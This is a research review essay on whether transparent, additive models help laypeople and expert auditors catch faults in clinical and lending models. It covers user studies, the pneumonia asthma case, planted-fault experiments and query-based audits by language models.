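| Deceptive reviews | Highlighting of random words | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Positive or negative, books | Four kinds of highlighting | Between 0 and +1; no interval goes beyond −1 or +2 |
| Positive or negative, beer | Four kinds of highlighting | Between −2 and 0; no interval goes beyond −3 or +1 |

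The second experiment's nulls are precise enough that they would pass an equivalence test with a margin of three points. But people could already tell a positive review from a negative one, and Guo and colleagues find that the explanations added almost nothing that people's decisions didn't already reflect. They conclude that their method would have predicted the failure. People did need help on the deception task, where their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of what an ideal reasoner could have gained from the text.

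The random highlighting shows how a positive result can mislead. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by seven points, compared with ten for the real highlighting, even though nobody can learn how a model works from words picked at random. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. Researchers who compared real highlighting only with no highlighting would have credited the explanation with all ten points. Advocates of transparency who cite a successful user study need to show that the explanation helped much more than a meaningless display would have.

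Guo and colleagues developed their account knowing the results of both experiments, so it still needs testing on new ones. They also had to recreate the explanations for the deception task because the published data did not include them. To estimate what an ideal reasoner could achieve, they had to group similar reviews. These choices affect the estimates of the room for improvement, though not the measured changes in accuracy.

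A lack of room for improvement does not explain why transparency showed no benefit in the apartment and bike experiments. In both, even people who saw every prediction did worse than the model alone, so they could have done better by following it more closely.

### What participants knew and what they stood to gain

People may also fail to use an explanation because the experiment gives them little reason to. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the right one. Participants need to know their options and how their answers will be scored, and to understand enough about how the evidence relates to the outcome.

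Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined study of flight bookings. Participants see details of a flight, a model's prediction of whether it will be late, and the model's confidence. They know the model is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late, and the description of the confidence figure is ambiguous. Even an ideal reasoner could not work out when to follow the model, so the results would not show that people relied on it too much.

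Real studies often have the same problem. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 experiments that drew conclusions about flaws in how people make decisions with AI. Only 10 gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition, and 14 paid everyone the same regardless of performance. Hullman and colleagues rate the apartment study as partially well defined. Its participants saw true prices during practice, but they received a flat fee ($2.50 in the first two experiments) regardless of how accurate their estimates were.

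This limits what the apartment results mean. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised comparison can still show whether a display changes behaviour, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues can say that showing the formula did not bring people's predictions closer to the model's. It is harder to say that participants used the formula badly, since their pay did not reward using it well. The bike study is less open to this objection because participants earned a bonus for accuracy and were told the model's average error.

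There is evidence that incentives affect whether explanations help. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on ai systems during decision-making* describes five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The researchers varied the effort the task required, for example by making the mazes harder, and what participants gained from engaging with it. They found that explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions, and they argue that people decide strategically whether an explanation is worth reading. If so, a null result from participants who earn nothing by reading a formula is a poor guide to what a judge or a loan officer with a lot at stake would do.

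However, higher stakes do not always make people look at explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these added to what they privately knew and made their decisions more accurate. People's choices are therefore an unreliable measure of whether an explanation would help. This matters for the bike study because one of its two main outcomes was whether people chose to use the model.

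### One model in two forms

The way a transparent model is presented makes a difference of its own, and the same model can be presented as rules or as a points table. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who has several late payments, or who has both high card use and a short credit history. A table that gives 2 points for several late payments, 1 for high card use and 1 for a short history, with refusal at 2 or more, would produce the same decision for every applicant.

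Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, ran a controlled experiment that presented one model both as a score and as rules. People relied more on the score than on the rules, and made more serious errors with it. The researchers then made the score look more complicated by replacing its whole numbers with decimals, and people behaved much as they had with the rules. In the lending example, this would be like changing the points to 2.13, 1.07 and 1.04 and the threshold to 2.1, which would not change the model's decision for any applicant.

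Both forms are fully transparent, so transparency alone cannot explain the difference. A null result for one display therefore does not show that transparency has no effect in general. The apartment experiments tested a list of coefficients, and the bike study tested a set of curves shown before the task began. Someone who accepts both results can still reasonably expect a different display to work.

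Changing the procedure can matter as much as changing the display. In the third apartment experiment, the formula did not hamper error correction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this is because people who priced an apartment before seeing the model were more likely to notice the apartment's odd layout. Research described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) also suggests that users may rely less blindly on an AI's output if they must commit to an initial hypothesis before seeing it.

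The sensitivity to form is also a problem for advocates. If two faithful descriptions of one model can lead to different decisions, then "transparent models help users" is too vague to be true or false until someone specifies the display, the task and the procedure. The untested displays may also be no better. In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) compared interpretable models with a black box while accounting for people's prior beliefs. They found that interpretable models can lead people to rely on a model more than the evidence warrants, and that the amount of overreliance varies between models that seem equally interpretable. This is evidence of harm, and a study with more statistical power would not remove it.

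A loan officer usually has to work with the score in whatever form the software shows it. An auditor who has the full formula can turn the score into rules, plot it, or recalculate it for hypothetical applicants, so they depend much less on how the designer chose to display it.

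## Transparency for expert inspection before use

None of the participants in the apartment or bike-rental experiments had to read a whole model and decide whether it was fit to use. The argument for giving an expert a transparent model for that job has four premises:

1. Some serious faults do not lower a model's accuracy on test data.
2. An expert who reads a transparent model notices these faults.
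3. The expert can tell a fault from a pattern that the model ought to use.
4. The expert can repair the fault without causing new harm.

The argument depends on all four. For example, an expert who notices every strange curve but misjudges which ones are wrong could make a good model worse.

### Faults that test accuracy misses

The standard example comes from a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models the project tried. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly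 chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

The project also tried a method that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger to such patients, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimate from pneumonia records from 1989 that a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 11%, that means a risk of 9%.

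Researchers normally test a model on patients whom they kept out of the training data. In this case, those patients had gone through the same hospitals. The ones with asthma had received the same intensive care, so a low predicted risk was accurate for them too. But the purpose of the model was to help decide whom to send home. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 25% of the asthma patients would have died at home:

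risk that the test data measure = P(death | asthma, usual care) = 9%

risk that the decision depends on = P(death | asthma, sent home) = 25%

A larger test set would only measure the 9% more precisely. A model that predicted the correct 25% would do worse on the test, because it would seem to overestimate the risk for every patient with asthma.

Other faults affect too few cases to change the average error. The apartment-price models explained 82% of the variation in prices, even though they badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. An analyst could in principle find that fault by checking the errors on such apartments separately, given enough sales of them, but no breakdown of the test results would have exposed the asthma fault.

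The first premise is therefore secure. It follows from how hospitals produced the data, so it doesn't depend on how people behave in experiments. Lengerich and colleagues found the same kind of reversal as in the asthma case in intensive-care records spanning three decades, where some measurements that indicate severe illness were associated with lower mortality.

### Whether experts notice the faults

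After reading the asthma rule, the pneumonia team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team rejected the neural networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For instance, if pregnant patients had also received unusually intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

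Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with curves to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model had 46 inputs and 10 terms for pairs of inputs, which made 56 plots to read. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846), a common black-box model. The plots clearly showed the asthma effect and two other suspicious effects that the original project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also got care sooner and more of it.

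This case suggests that experts miss faults even in models they can read, though advocates usually tell it as a success for transparency. The original team had chosen a model they could read in full, and they had just seen one fault of this kind. Lengerich and colleagues report that these effects appear whatever type of model one fits, so the logistic regression may well have contained them. If it did, the team overlooked them. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) offers a partial explanation: the rule-based system had not learned any rule about chest pain, so reading the rules could not have revealed that effect.

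The missed faults can substantially lower a patient's predicted risk. Lengerich and colleagues put the reduction in the odds of death at more than 30% for chest pain and 18% for chronic lung disease. In an additive model these reductions multiply, so someone with both conditions and an otherwise average risk of 11% would get a prediction below 7%, and correcting the asthma term would not change it.

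As evidence for the second premise, the pneumonia case lacks a comparison group, such as a second team that could only query the neural network, for example by asking for its prediction for the same patient with and without asthma. It also lacks a count of the faults that everyone missed, so the three discoveries could be three out of three or three out of thirty. To get such a count, researchers need models whose faults they already know. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) uses such models to test an auditor that works by queries alone.

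The apartment-price study contains a second example of successful inspection, though the researchers did not present it as one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wanted apartments whose prices their models would get wrong, and they write that both of their choices "exploited the models' large coefficient ($350,000) for the number of bathrooms". Two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the predicted price, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers found a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms in the sales data and invented a one-bedroom with three.

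The researchers who wrote the formula used it to work out where the model would fail, but laypeople who saw the formula corrected that failure less than laypeople who didn't see it. This is a reason to think user results are only weakly linked to auditor results, although it is only an anecdote. The researchers had built the models and needed to find only one fault, and they could have found the same $350,000 difference by running two queries that differed by a single bathroom. The apartment is also invented and has no true price, so their claim that the model overprices it rests on judgement.

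### What happens when researchers plant the faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, come much closer to a proper test. They recruited 11 data scientists at a large technology company and gave each a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six received an additive model with its plots, and the other five received a black-box model of about the same accuracy, explained with SHAP. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each. They gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

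Participants caught 2.5 of the six problems on average. Two of the six were not faults that anyone could see in the model, and most participants recognised those. One was that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and the other was that 20 misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve a model. The other four were faults in the data:

| Planted fault | How the researchers planted it | Found by |
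|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | Replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal workers three labels that meant the same thing | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |

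Participants detected the faults in 11 of 44 possible cases, even though the researchers had pointed them to the right input each time. The age fault produced a conspicuous spike in predicted income at age 38. One participant with the additive model noticed the spike but accepted it, commenting, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

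It may be better to measure what a group of inspectors finds than what one inspector finds. If three people each had a 25% chance of spotting a fault, and their misses were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of them spotted it. For the duplicate categories, which one person in 11 found, the chance would still be only about 25%. Inspectors with similar training probably tend to miss the same things, which would lower both figures.

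The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, showing about half of them additive-model displays and the other half SHAP displays, and asked what the axes of the plots represented. For the plots of single inputs, 1.9% accurately described the score axis, and 47.6% did not understand it at all. This is a demanding test, since a person can see that a curve goes the wrong way without being able to define its units. About two thirds still rated the model as ready for deployment.

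For some participants, the researchers scrambled the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable but not significantly less willing to deploy it, so their inspection failed as validation.

Other results from the survey favour transparent models. People with the additive model answered factual questions about the displays more accurately than people with SHAP, and with less mental effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names were scrambled. Participants with more machine-learning experience read the displays better and gave lower deployment ratings, though these correlations come from an exploratory analysis. Kaur and colleagues provide some evidence that additive models are easier to inspect than SHAP explanations of a black box, and fairly strong evidence that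 ordinary data scientists are not good at inspecting either. The survey had no group without a display, so it cannot show how much the plots helped.

Doctors have done better at reading plots. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) showed 12 doctors at a German university hospital eight plots from a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. After a ten-minute training video, the doctors judged whether statements about the plots were true, for example that risk was lowest at a respiratory rate of about 20 breaths per minute. They were right 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so this is the score one would expect if they knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. Complicated shapes, weak effects and outlying values made the plots harder to read.

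The full model had 68 plots, and the doctors saw eight that the researchers had selected. In the same paper as the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues describe a far bigger additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They examined only the six largest contributions to the predictions for each of three patients. Such a check could easily miss a fault in a term that matters only to a small group of patients. The second premise is therefore plausible for models with few terms and attentive experts, but it gets weaker as the number of terms grows.

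### Telling a fault from a true pattern

Caruana recalls that when the pneumonia team asked doctors about the asthma rule, the doctors said it was probably a true pattern. One possible explanation, they said, was that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek care sooner, and hospitals then treat them quickly and aggressively. The expert's job was therefore harder than spotting an error in the data, because the pattern was real and was dangerous only for the decision the hospitals wanted to make. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want the model to keep the rule, because asthma patients really were less likely to die.

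A formula does not show how a pattern arose or what someone will use the model for. The doctors supplied both from their own knowledge. Their account is convincing, but it remained a hypothesis in the pneumonia data because none of the 46 inputs recorded the treatment patients later received.

Lengerich and colleagues checked similar explanations against intensive-care records that include treatments. Very high blood sodium is dangerous, yet patients with levels above 155 mEq/L were less likely to die than patients at 145. The records show that doctors gave more water and electrolytes at levels above about 150, which fits the explanation that treatment lowered the risk. Lengerich and colleagues also wrote statistical tests that automatically search each curve for sudden jumps and reversals. A program can therefore find some odd patterns, but interpreting them still takes medical knowledge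 and, ideally, treatment data.

The cause of a pattern often stays unclear. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and a change of insurance might explain the first jump, and that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They add that either jump could also come from overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data, or from correlations with other variables.

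Experts also disagree about what to exclude from a model. Hegselmann and colleagues showed 12 doctors a set of plots from a model. The team that selected the plots thought half of them contradicted medical knowledge, but the doctors did not agree on which ones to exclude. The researchers had expected this because their question left a lot of room for interpretation, but a hospital that validates a model has to answer the same question.

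Some of these disagreements are about values. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) watched seven data scientists examine an additive model of loan repayment. In the model, the chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt increased from zero to 3% of income, then fell at higher levels of debt. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of those five removed it anyway. One argued that other inputs already captured inexperience, and the other did not want to penalise people for having no debt. Of the other three, one kept the rise and one would not change it without asking finance experts.

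Two participants also said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns at work because American lenders must explain refusals to applicants. Such patterns can be correct even when they are hard to explain to a customer.

The third premise is safest where theory settles what a curve should look like. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) applies additive models to lateral spreading, in which an earthquake makes the ground slide sideways, and adjusts the curves only for inputs whose physical effects are well understood. Theory settles such questions less often in medicine, and researchers do not always consult clinicians. *Explainability in action* (2026) takes the inputs that an additive model and other methods rank as important on four healthcare datasets and compares them with risk factors from earlier publications. The paper states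 that no clinician-led review took place and that the comparison is not evidence of clinical usefulness.

### Repairing the model without new harm

Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the asthma term by either deleting it, so that asthma has no effect on the prediction, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Both repairs are simple in an additive model because each term is separate. Training also centres every term on zero, so removing one does not change the average prediction.

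Caruana recommends keeping variables such as asthma in the data and editing the finished model. Removing asthma and retraining would be less reliable, because the curves for related inputs, such as wheezing, could change to take over part of its effect, making the fault harder to see.

Deleting the term only partly fixes the model. In the example above, it would raise the predicted risk for asthma patients from 9% to 11%, but their risk if sent home was 25%. To reach 25%, an editor would have to add a large positive effect by hand, without being able to estimate its size from the data.

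Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits. It displays each curve and lets the user flatten it, smooth it or force it to keep rising. It also shows how each edit affects accuracy, overall and for particular groups, and keeps a record so that users can undo their changes. Working with a physician on their team, they used it to delete the asthma effect from the pneumonia model. They call this edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk.

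The editors also changed the curve for age, which dropped sharply after 100. They gave patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones, because the physicians feared that the model would otherwise deny them care. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The drop may have appeared only because the data included so few very old patients, but Caruana and colleagues had also raised the possibility that people who live that long are unusually robust. The editors did not know which explanation was true and chose the error that seemed less harmful.

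Another physician on the team edited a model that predicts who needs treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on data from 26,564 children. One edit raised the predicted risk at very low blood pressures. Many such readings are probably measurement errors, so the edit may cause false alarms, but the physician considered a missed case much worse. Wang and colleagues note that they might edit a prostate cancer screening model in the opposite direction, because false alarms do more harm there.

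The seven data scientists rated the tool 6.14 for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment on seven-point scales. But each session lasted only about an hour, and participants worked from a list of suggested edits. The study shows that people can edit an additive model and like doing so. It did not measure whether they found faults or whether their edits improved the model. One participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted. Wang and colleagues agree that their safeguards cannot stop a user from introducing a harmful bias or deliberately manipulating the predictions.

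A hospital team, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), carried out the whole process at a realistic scale in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. They used records of 15,589 stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. They limited the model to 100 plots so that people could read them all. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed in advance on what would count as a problem, then reviewed the plots together and removed those they judged unsafe.

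The finished model used 67 inputs and had an AUC of 0.680, about the same as a leading type of black-box model (0.665) given the uncertainty in both figures. The inspection evidently did not ruin the model's accuracy. It is unknown whether the inspection made the model safer, because no second team inspected the same plots and nobody tested whether keeping the removed ones would have harmed patients.

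That gap is hard to close because test data that cannot reveal a fault, such as the asthma fault, cannot confirm its repair either. A good edit may even lower the accuracy score. Wang and colleagues accept that accuracy is a secondary measure and planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital. But a hospital that only recorded the predictions, without acting on them, would learn little about a fault like the asthma one, because its patients would still receive the usual care. Withholding that care to find out would be unethical.

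Some edits are still safer than others. If an editor raises the predicted risk for asthma patients, the hospital keeps admitting them, as it already does, so the main harm if the editor is wrong is some unnecessary hospital stays. Lowering a predicted risk can take care away from people who now receive it. An editor who only raises predicted risks can defend the fourth premise without outcome data, but the resulting model sends fewer patients home.

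## Whether auditors need a transparent model

Auditors can find a transparent model's faults by reading its formula, but this favours transparent models only if auditors could not find the same faults as easily in a model they cannot read. The main alternative is query access, which lets auditors submit inputs and see the model's outputs. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare this to crash-testing a car, and compare having the model's internal numbers as well to being able to inspect every part. They argue that auditors need at least query access. Auditors can use it to see how the finished model behaves, including on cases that have not come up yet, and can run the same tests on any kind of model. The company can also keep its formula secret.

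### How much queries reveal

An examiner who cannot see the invented points table for credit can still catch the swapped late-payments row by submitting the same applicant twice, once with no late payments and once with two, and comparing the scores. Recovering the whole table would take eight queries in total, one for a baseline applicant and one for each remaining value of each input (1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8).

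Eight queries are enough only if the examiner knows that the model is additive, so that a longer credit history adds the same number of points for everyone. If the model could combine its inputs in any way, each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible kinds of applicant might have its own score, and the examiner would have to try them all. With 25 yes-or-no inputs, an additive model takes 26 queries and an arbitrary one takes 2^25, or about 34 million.

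Trained models are seldom that irregular, and a sample of queries usually shows most of what they do. But it cannot rule out odd behaviour on combinations nobody tried. This is part of why Casper, Ezell and colleagues object to relying on queries in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so their results depend on which ones they pick. The paper is mainly about large models that produce text or images. An auditor has far fewer possible inputs to search when a model uses 25 columns of patient data.

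### A test with queries alone

Researchers can use a planted-fault test to measure how well queries work. They put known faults into some copies of a model, mix these with clean copies, and count how many faults an auditor finds without being told which copies have them.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang ran such a test on models that predict how stroke patients will fare. The models used 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, from the records of a 1990s trial of 19,435 patients. One set of models predicted death within six months, and the other predicted death or dependency. Each set had two additive models (a logistic regression with some curved terms, and a boosted model made of curves and a few terms for pairs of inputs) and two black boxes (boosted trees and a neural network). All eight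 were about equally accurate, with AUCs (also called C statistics) of 0.789 to 0.794, so Rudin's rule would favour the additive models.

Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model, 24 in all. Each flaw changed the model's log-odds, the total an additive model computes and then converts into a probability. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a 50% risk to 27%.

| Planted fault | What it did to the log-odds | Models in which the auditor found it |
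|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | Subtracted 1 for 6% to 13% of patients, such as women who had lost half their field of vision | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | Subtracted twice the factor's effect, so that an increase of 0.8 became a decrease of 0.8 | 7 of 8 |
| Implausible step | Added or subtracted 1 above some age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke | 8 of 8 |

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write and run code that sent data on made-up patients to the stroke model and received its predictions, but it could not see inside the model. Its instructions asked for problems of exactly these three kinds but did not mention planted faults. It audited each of the 32 models three times, typically taking about 16 minutes.

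GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. The three audits of each model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 of 24 faults, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. It found all 12 faults in the black boxes and 11 of the 12 in the additive models. It missed only the smallest reversal, which was in a logistic regression. One fault it found affected only 1% of patients, but it was also the largest, because it made unconscious patients look much safer than they were.

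A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. They knew the three kinds of fault when they wrote it and gave it a list of ten established risk factors to check for reversals, whereas the language model had to supply that medical knowledge itself. For familiar kinds of fault, an auditor with query access may therefore need neither a transparent model nor a language model. The asthma effect in the pneumonia data was such a reversal, and a script that queried each risk factor would probably have caught it.

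This is much better than the record of Kaur and colleagues' data scientists, who detected a quarter of the data faults even with additive plots or SHAP displays. But the faults were different, and those in the stroke models were mostly large. Liu and Yang didn't test human auditors or any kind of fault that hadn't been announced in advance, and they tested few small faults.

They also did not show any auditor a transparent model's own formula. That comparison would have been lopsided because they added each fault to the model's output as a separate term, so anyone who read the complete formula of a flawed copy would have seen the fault written out. A model that learns a fault from its data may spread it across several inputs, which makes the fault harder to read in the formula and to detect with queries.

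### Too many reported problems

GPT-6 Astra reported far more problems than Liu and Yang had planted. There were 1,132, of which a program could check 1,089. Liu and Yang had fixed the rules in advance. A step or a subgroup had to shift the log-odds by at least 0.25 in the reported direction, and a reversed risk factor had to be reversed on average. They expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did. They then sorted the failures into categories that they devised after seeing the results:

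| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Present in the model, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

The last row accounts for 15% of the checkable reports. Most of the other failed reports described something real but minor. Nearly all the small effects were steps in the boosted trees and the boosted additive model, whose predictions change in small jumps by design. The median size of these effects was 0.15, enough to move a 50% risk to about 54%.

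The planted fault came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful audits, but 21 of the 24 audits of clean models also listed problems, and a hospital does not know in advance which kind of model it has. Suppose it audits 100 models, 10 of which have a serious fault. At the rates in this test, the serious fault would come first for about nine of those 10 models, and something else would come first for about 79 of the other 90. Only about one in nine of the top problems would be a serious fault. If a program first discarded every list whose top problem failed the check, the share would rise to about three in ten. The true share might be somewhat higher, because the "clean" models had no planted fault but may have had others.

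### What the weights add

In each audit, GPT-6 Astra also had to write a formula that imitated the model. The formula could contain straight-line terms, products of two inputs, and hinge terms, b × max(x − k, 0). A hinge stays at zero until x reaches k and then rises or falls in a straight line, so a few hinges can approximate a curve. A product captures an effect that depends on two inputs jointly. With enough such terms, a program can imitate most models of this kind by querying them on thousands of made-up patients and choosing the values of b and k that bring the formula's predictions closest to the model's.

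The resulting formulas reproduced an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a 42-term formula of the sort an analyst might fit. But the resulting formulas had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of which were products. They fail Lipton's strict test of transparency as badly as a long list of rules does. Liu and Yang accept that no clinician could read one at a glance, but another program can easily use them.

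Even a very faithful formula can miss a fault that affects few people. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 1, and a fault lowers them by 1 for 1% of patients. A formula that left out the fault but otherwise matched the model exactly would have an average squared error of 0.01 × 1² = 0.01, so it would still reproduce 99% of the variance.

Liu and Yang repeated the audits of the two clean neural networks with the weights available (the numbers a network uses in its calculation), and the descriptions were hardly any better. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had already found much the same with simulated patients. They trained networks of up to 38,401 weights to predict death after a brain haemorrhage. Some contained a planted effect, such as a risk that climbs once a made-up laboratory value passes 6, and one had learned from records that understated deaths among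 women farmers over 65. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it did as well with queries as with the weights. Without that ability, it could read the weights of small networks but became unreliable at 3,457 weights.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted faults in small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention. Four written rules determined the right answer. Most of the faults made a network ignore one rule or apply the wrong threshold. The rarest was a hidden trigger, which let through requests that named a missing structure if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audited the networks either by reading the weights, without a calculator, or by submitting up to 150 test requests.

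| Test | With the weights | With queries alone |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage networks: recovering a planted effect | 27 of 27 audits | 12 of 12 audits |
| Haemorrhage networks: finding the understated risk | 3 of 3 audits | 3 of 3 audits |
| Stroke networks: variation reproduced | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Radiotherapy networks: ignored rule or wrong threshold | 15 of 15 networks | 5 of 5 networks |
| Radiotherapy networks: hidden trigger | 1 of 3 networks | 1 of 3 networks |

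The numbers are small but consistent. An auditor who can query a small network and run calculations gains little from seeing inside it. This is weaker evidence against transparent models than it may seem, because nobody can follow a calculation with thousands of weights, so a network with published weights is still a black box. None of these studies tested transparency, which would require giving one group of auditors a readable formula and another group only query access to the same model.

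### Reading additive models

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest experiment to such a test. The same paper contains the furniture-price task in Haag's meta-analysis. The experiment used a fault from Kaur and colleagues' study, in which missing ages were filled in badly, producing a spike at age 38. Chen and colleagues asked 80 laypeople, 20 for each kind of display, whether various models had this fault. Each person practised on 15 models with feedback and then judged 15 more without it. The researchers also trained a program on the same information to see how much each display could reveal in principle.

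| Display | Laypeople's accuracy | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP explanations of a black box | 67.4% | 100% |
| Effects from an additive model | 64.4% | 100% |
| LIME explanations of a black box | 48.0% | 75.9% |
| Predictions only | 40.7% | 67.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. People who saw the additive model's effects did significantly better than people who saw only predictions (p = 0.001). So a readable model did help laypeople when their task was to find a fault instead of making a prediction, which is a reason not to assume that the earlier null results apply to auditing. But people who saw SHAP explanations of a black box did just as well. The comparison between those two groups is imprecise, because the 95% interval, judging by the spread of individual scores, runs from about 11 points in favour of the additive model to about 17 in favour of SHAP. The underlying models also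 differed.

The people who saw only predictions could not choose the cases, so they did not have query access. An auditor with query access might ask for predictions for the same person at ages 37, 38 and 39, and a spike at 38 would be obvious.

For a while, additive models also had the advantage that language models could read them. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 an additive model of pneumonia deaths. The model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so they supplied one curve at a time and then asked for the most surprising effects. GPT-4 pointed out impossible negative readings of albumin, a blood protein, and a drop in predicted risk at heart rates of 170 to 200.

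Lengerich and colleagues planted no faults, so they could not calculate a hit rate. Some of their results are discouraging. GPT-4's summary listed six inputs but left out asthma. It included blood pressure because the risk fell as pressure rose, although very low pressure is a well-known danger for hospital patients. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older model, about a pneumonia model without supplying one, it invented five surprises.

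In 2023, some researchers thought it unlikely that language models could explain a complex black box directly. The stroke audits have made that judgement outdated. GPT-6 Astra could run experiments on the neural network, so it did not have to take in the whole network at once.

### Where a readable formula still helps

Query access depends on the owner's cooperation. Cen and Alur point out that several laws protect trade secrets and personal data by limiting what auditors may see. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the auditor must use records of past applicants if there are enough of them, and so might never submit a test case. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know what the tests are can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Anyone who has a bank's points table can calculate any applicant's score without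 asking the bank. Publishing a neural network's weights would also allow unlimited queries, so part of this benefit comes from publication rather than readability. An owner who refuses queries to protect a secret is also unlikely to publish the table.

Faults that depend on rare inputs are a better argument for a readable formula. In Nusrat and Nusrat's networks, the volume to be treated ranged from 80 to 400 cubic centimetres, so the trigger covered about 1.25% of the range. If 30 of the 150 test requests named a missing structure and had volumes picked at random, the chance that at least one of them hit the trigger would be:

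1 − (1 − 0.0125)^30 ≈ 31%

More queries help a great deal. Nusrat and Nusrat ran all their main networks on about 400,000 requests each in under a second, which exposed every flawed one. But they could recognise the errors only because four rules gave the right answer to every request, and hospitals rarely have such rules. A short list of readable rules would show the trigger on its own line, and a physicist might well ask what was special about 212 to 216, but if the model had thousands of terms, perhaps nobody would read that far.

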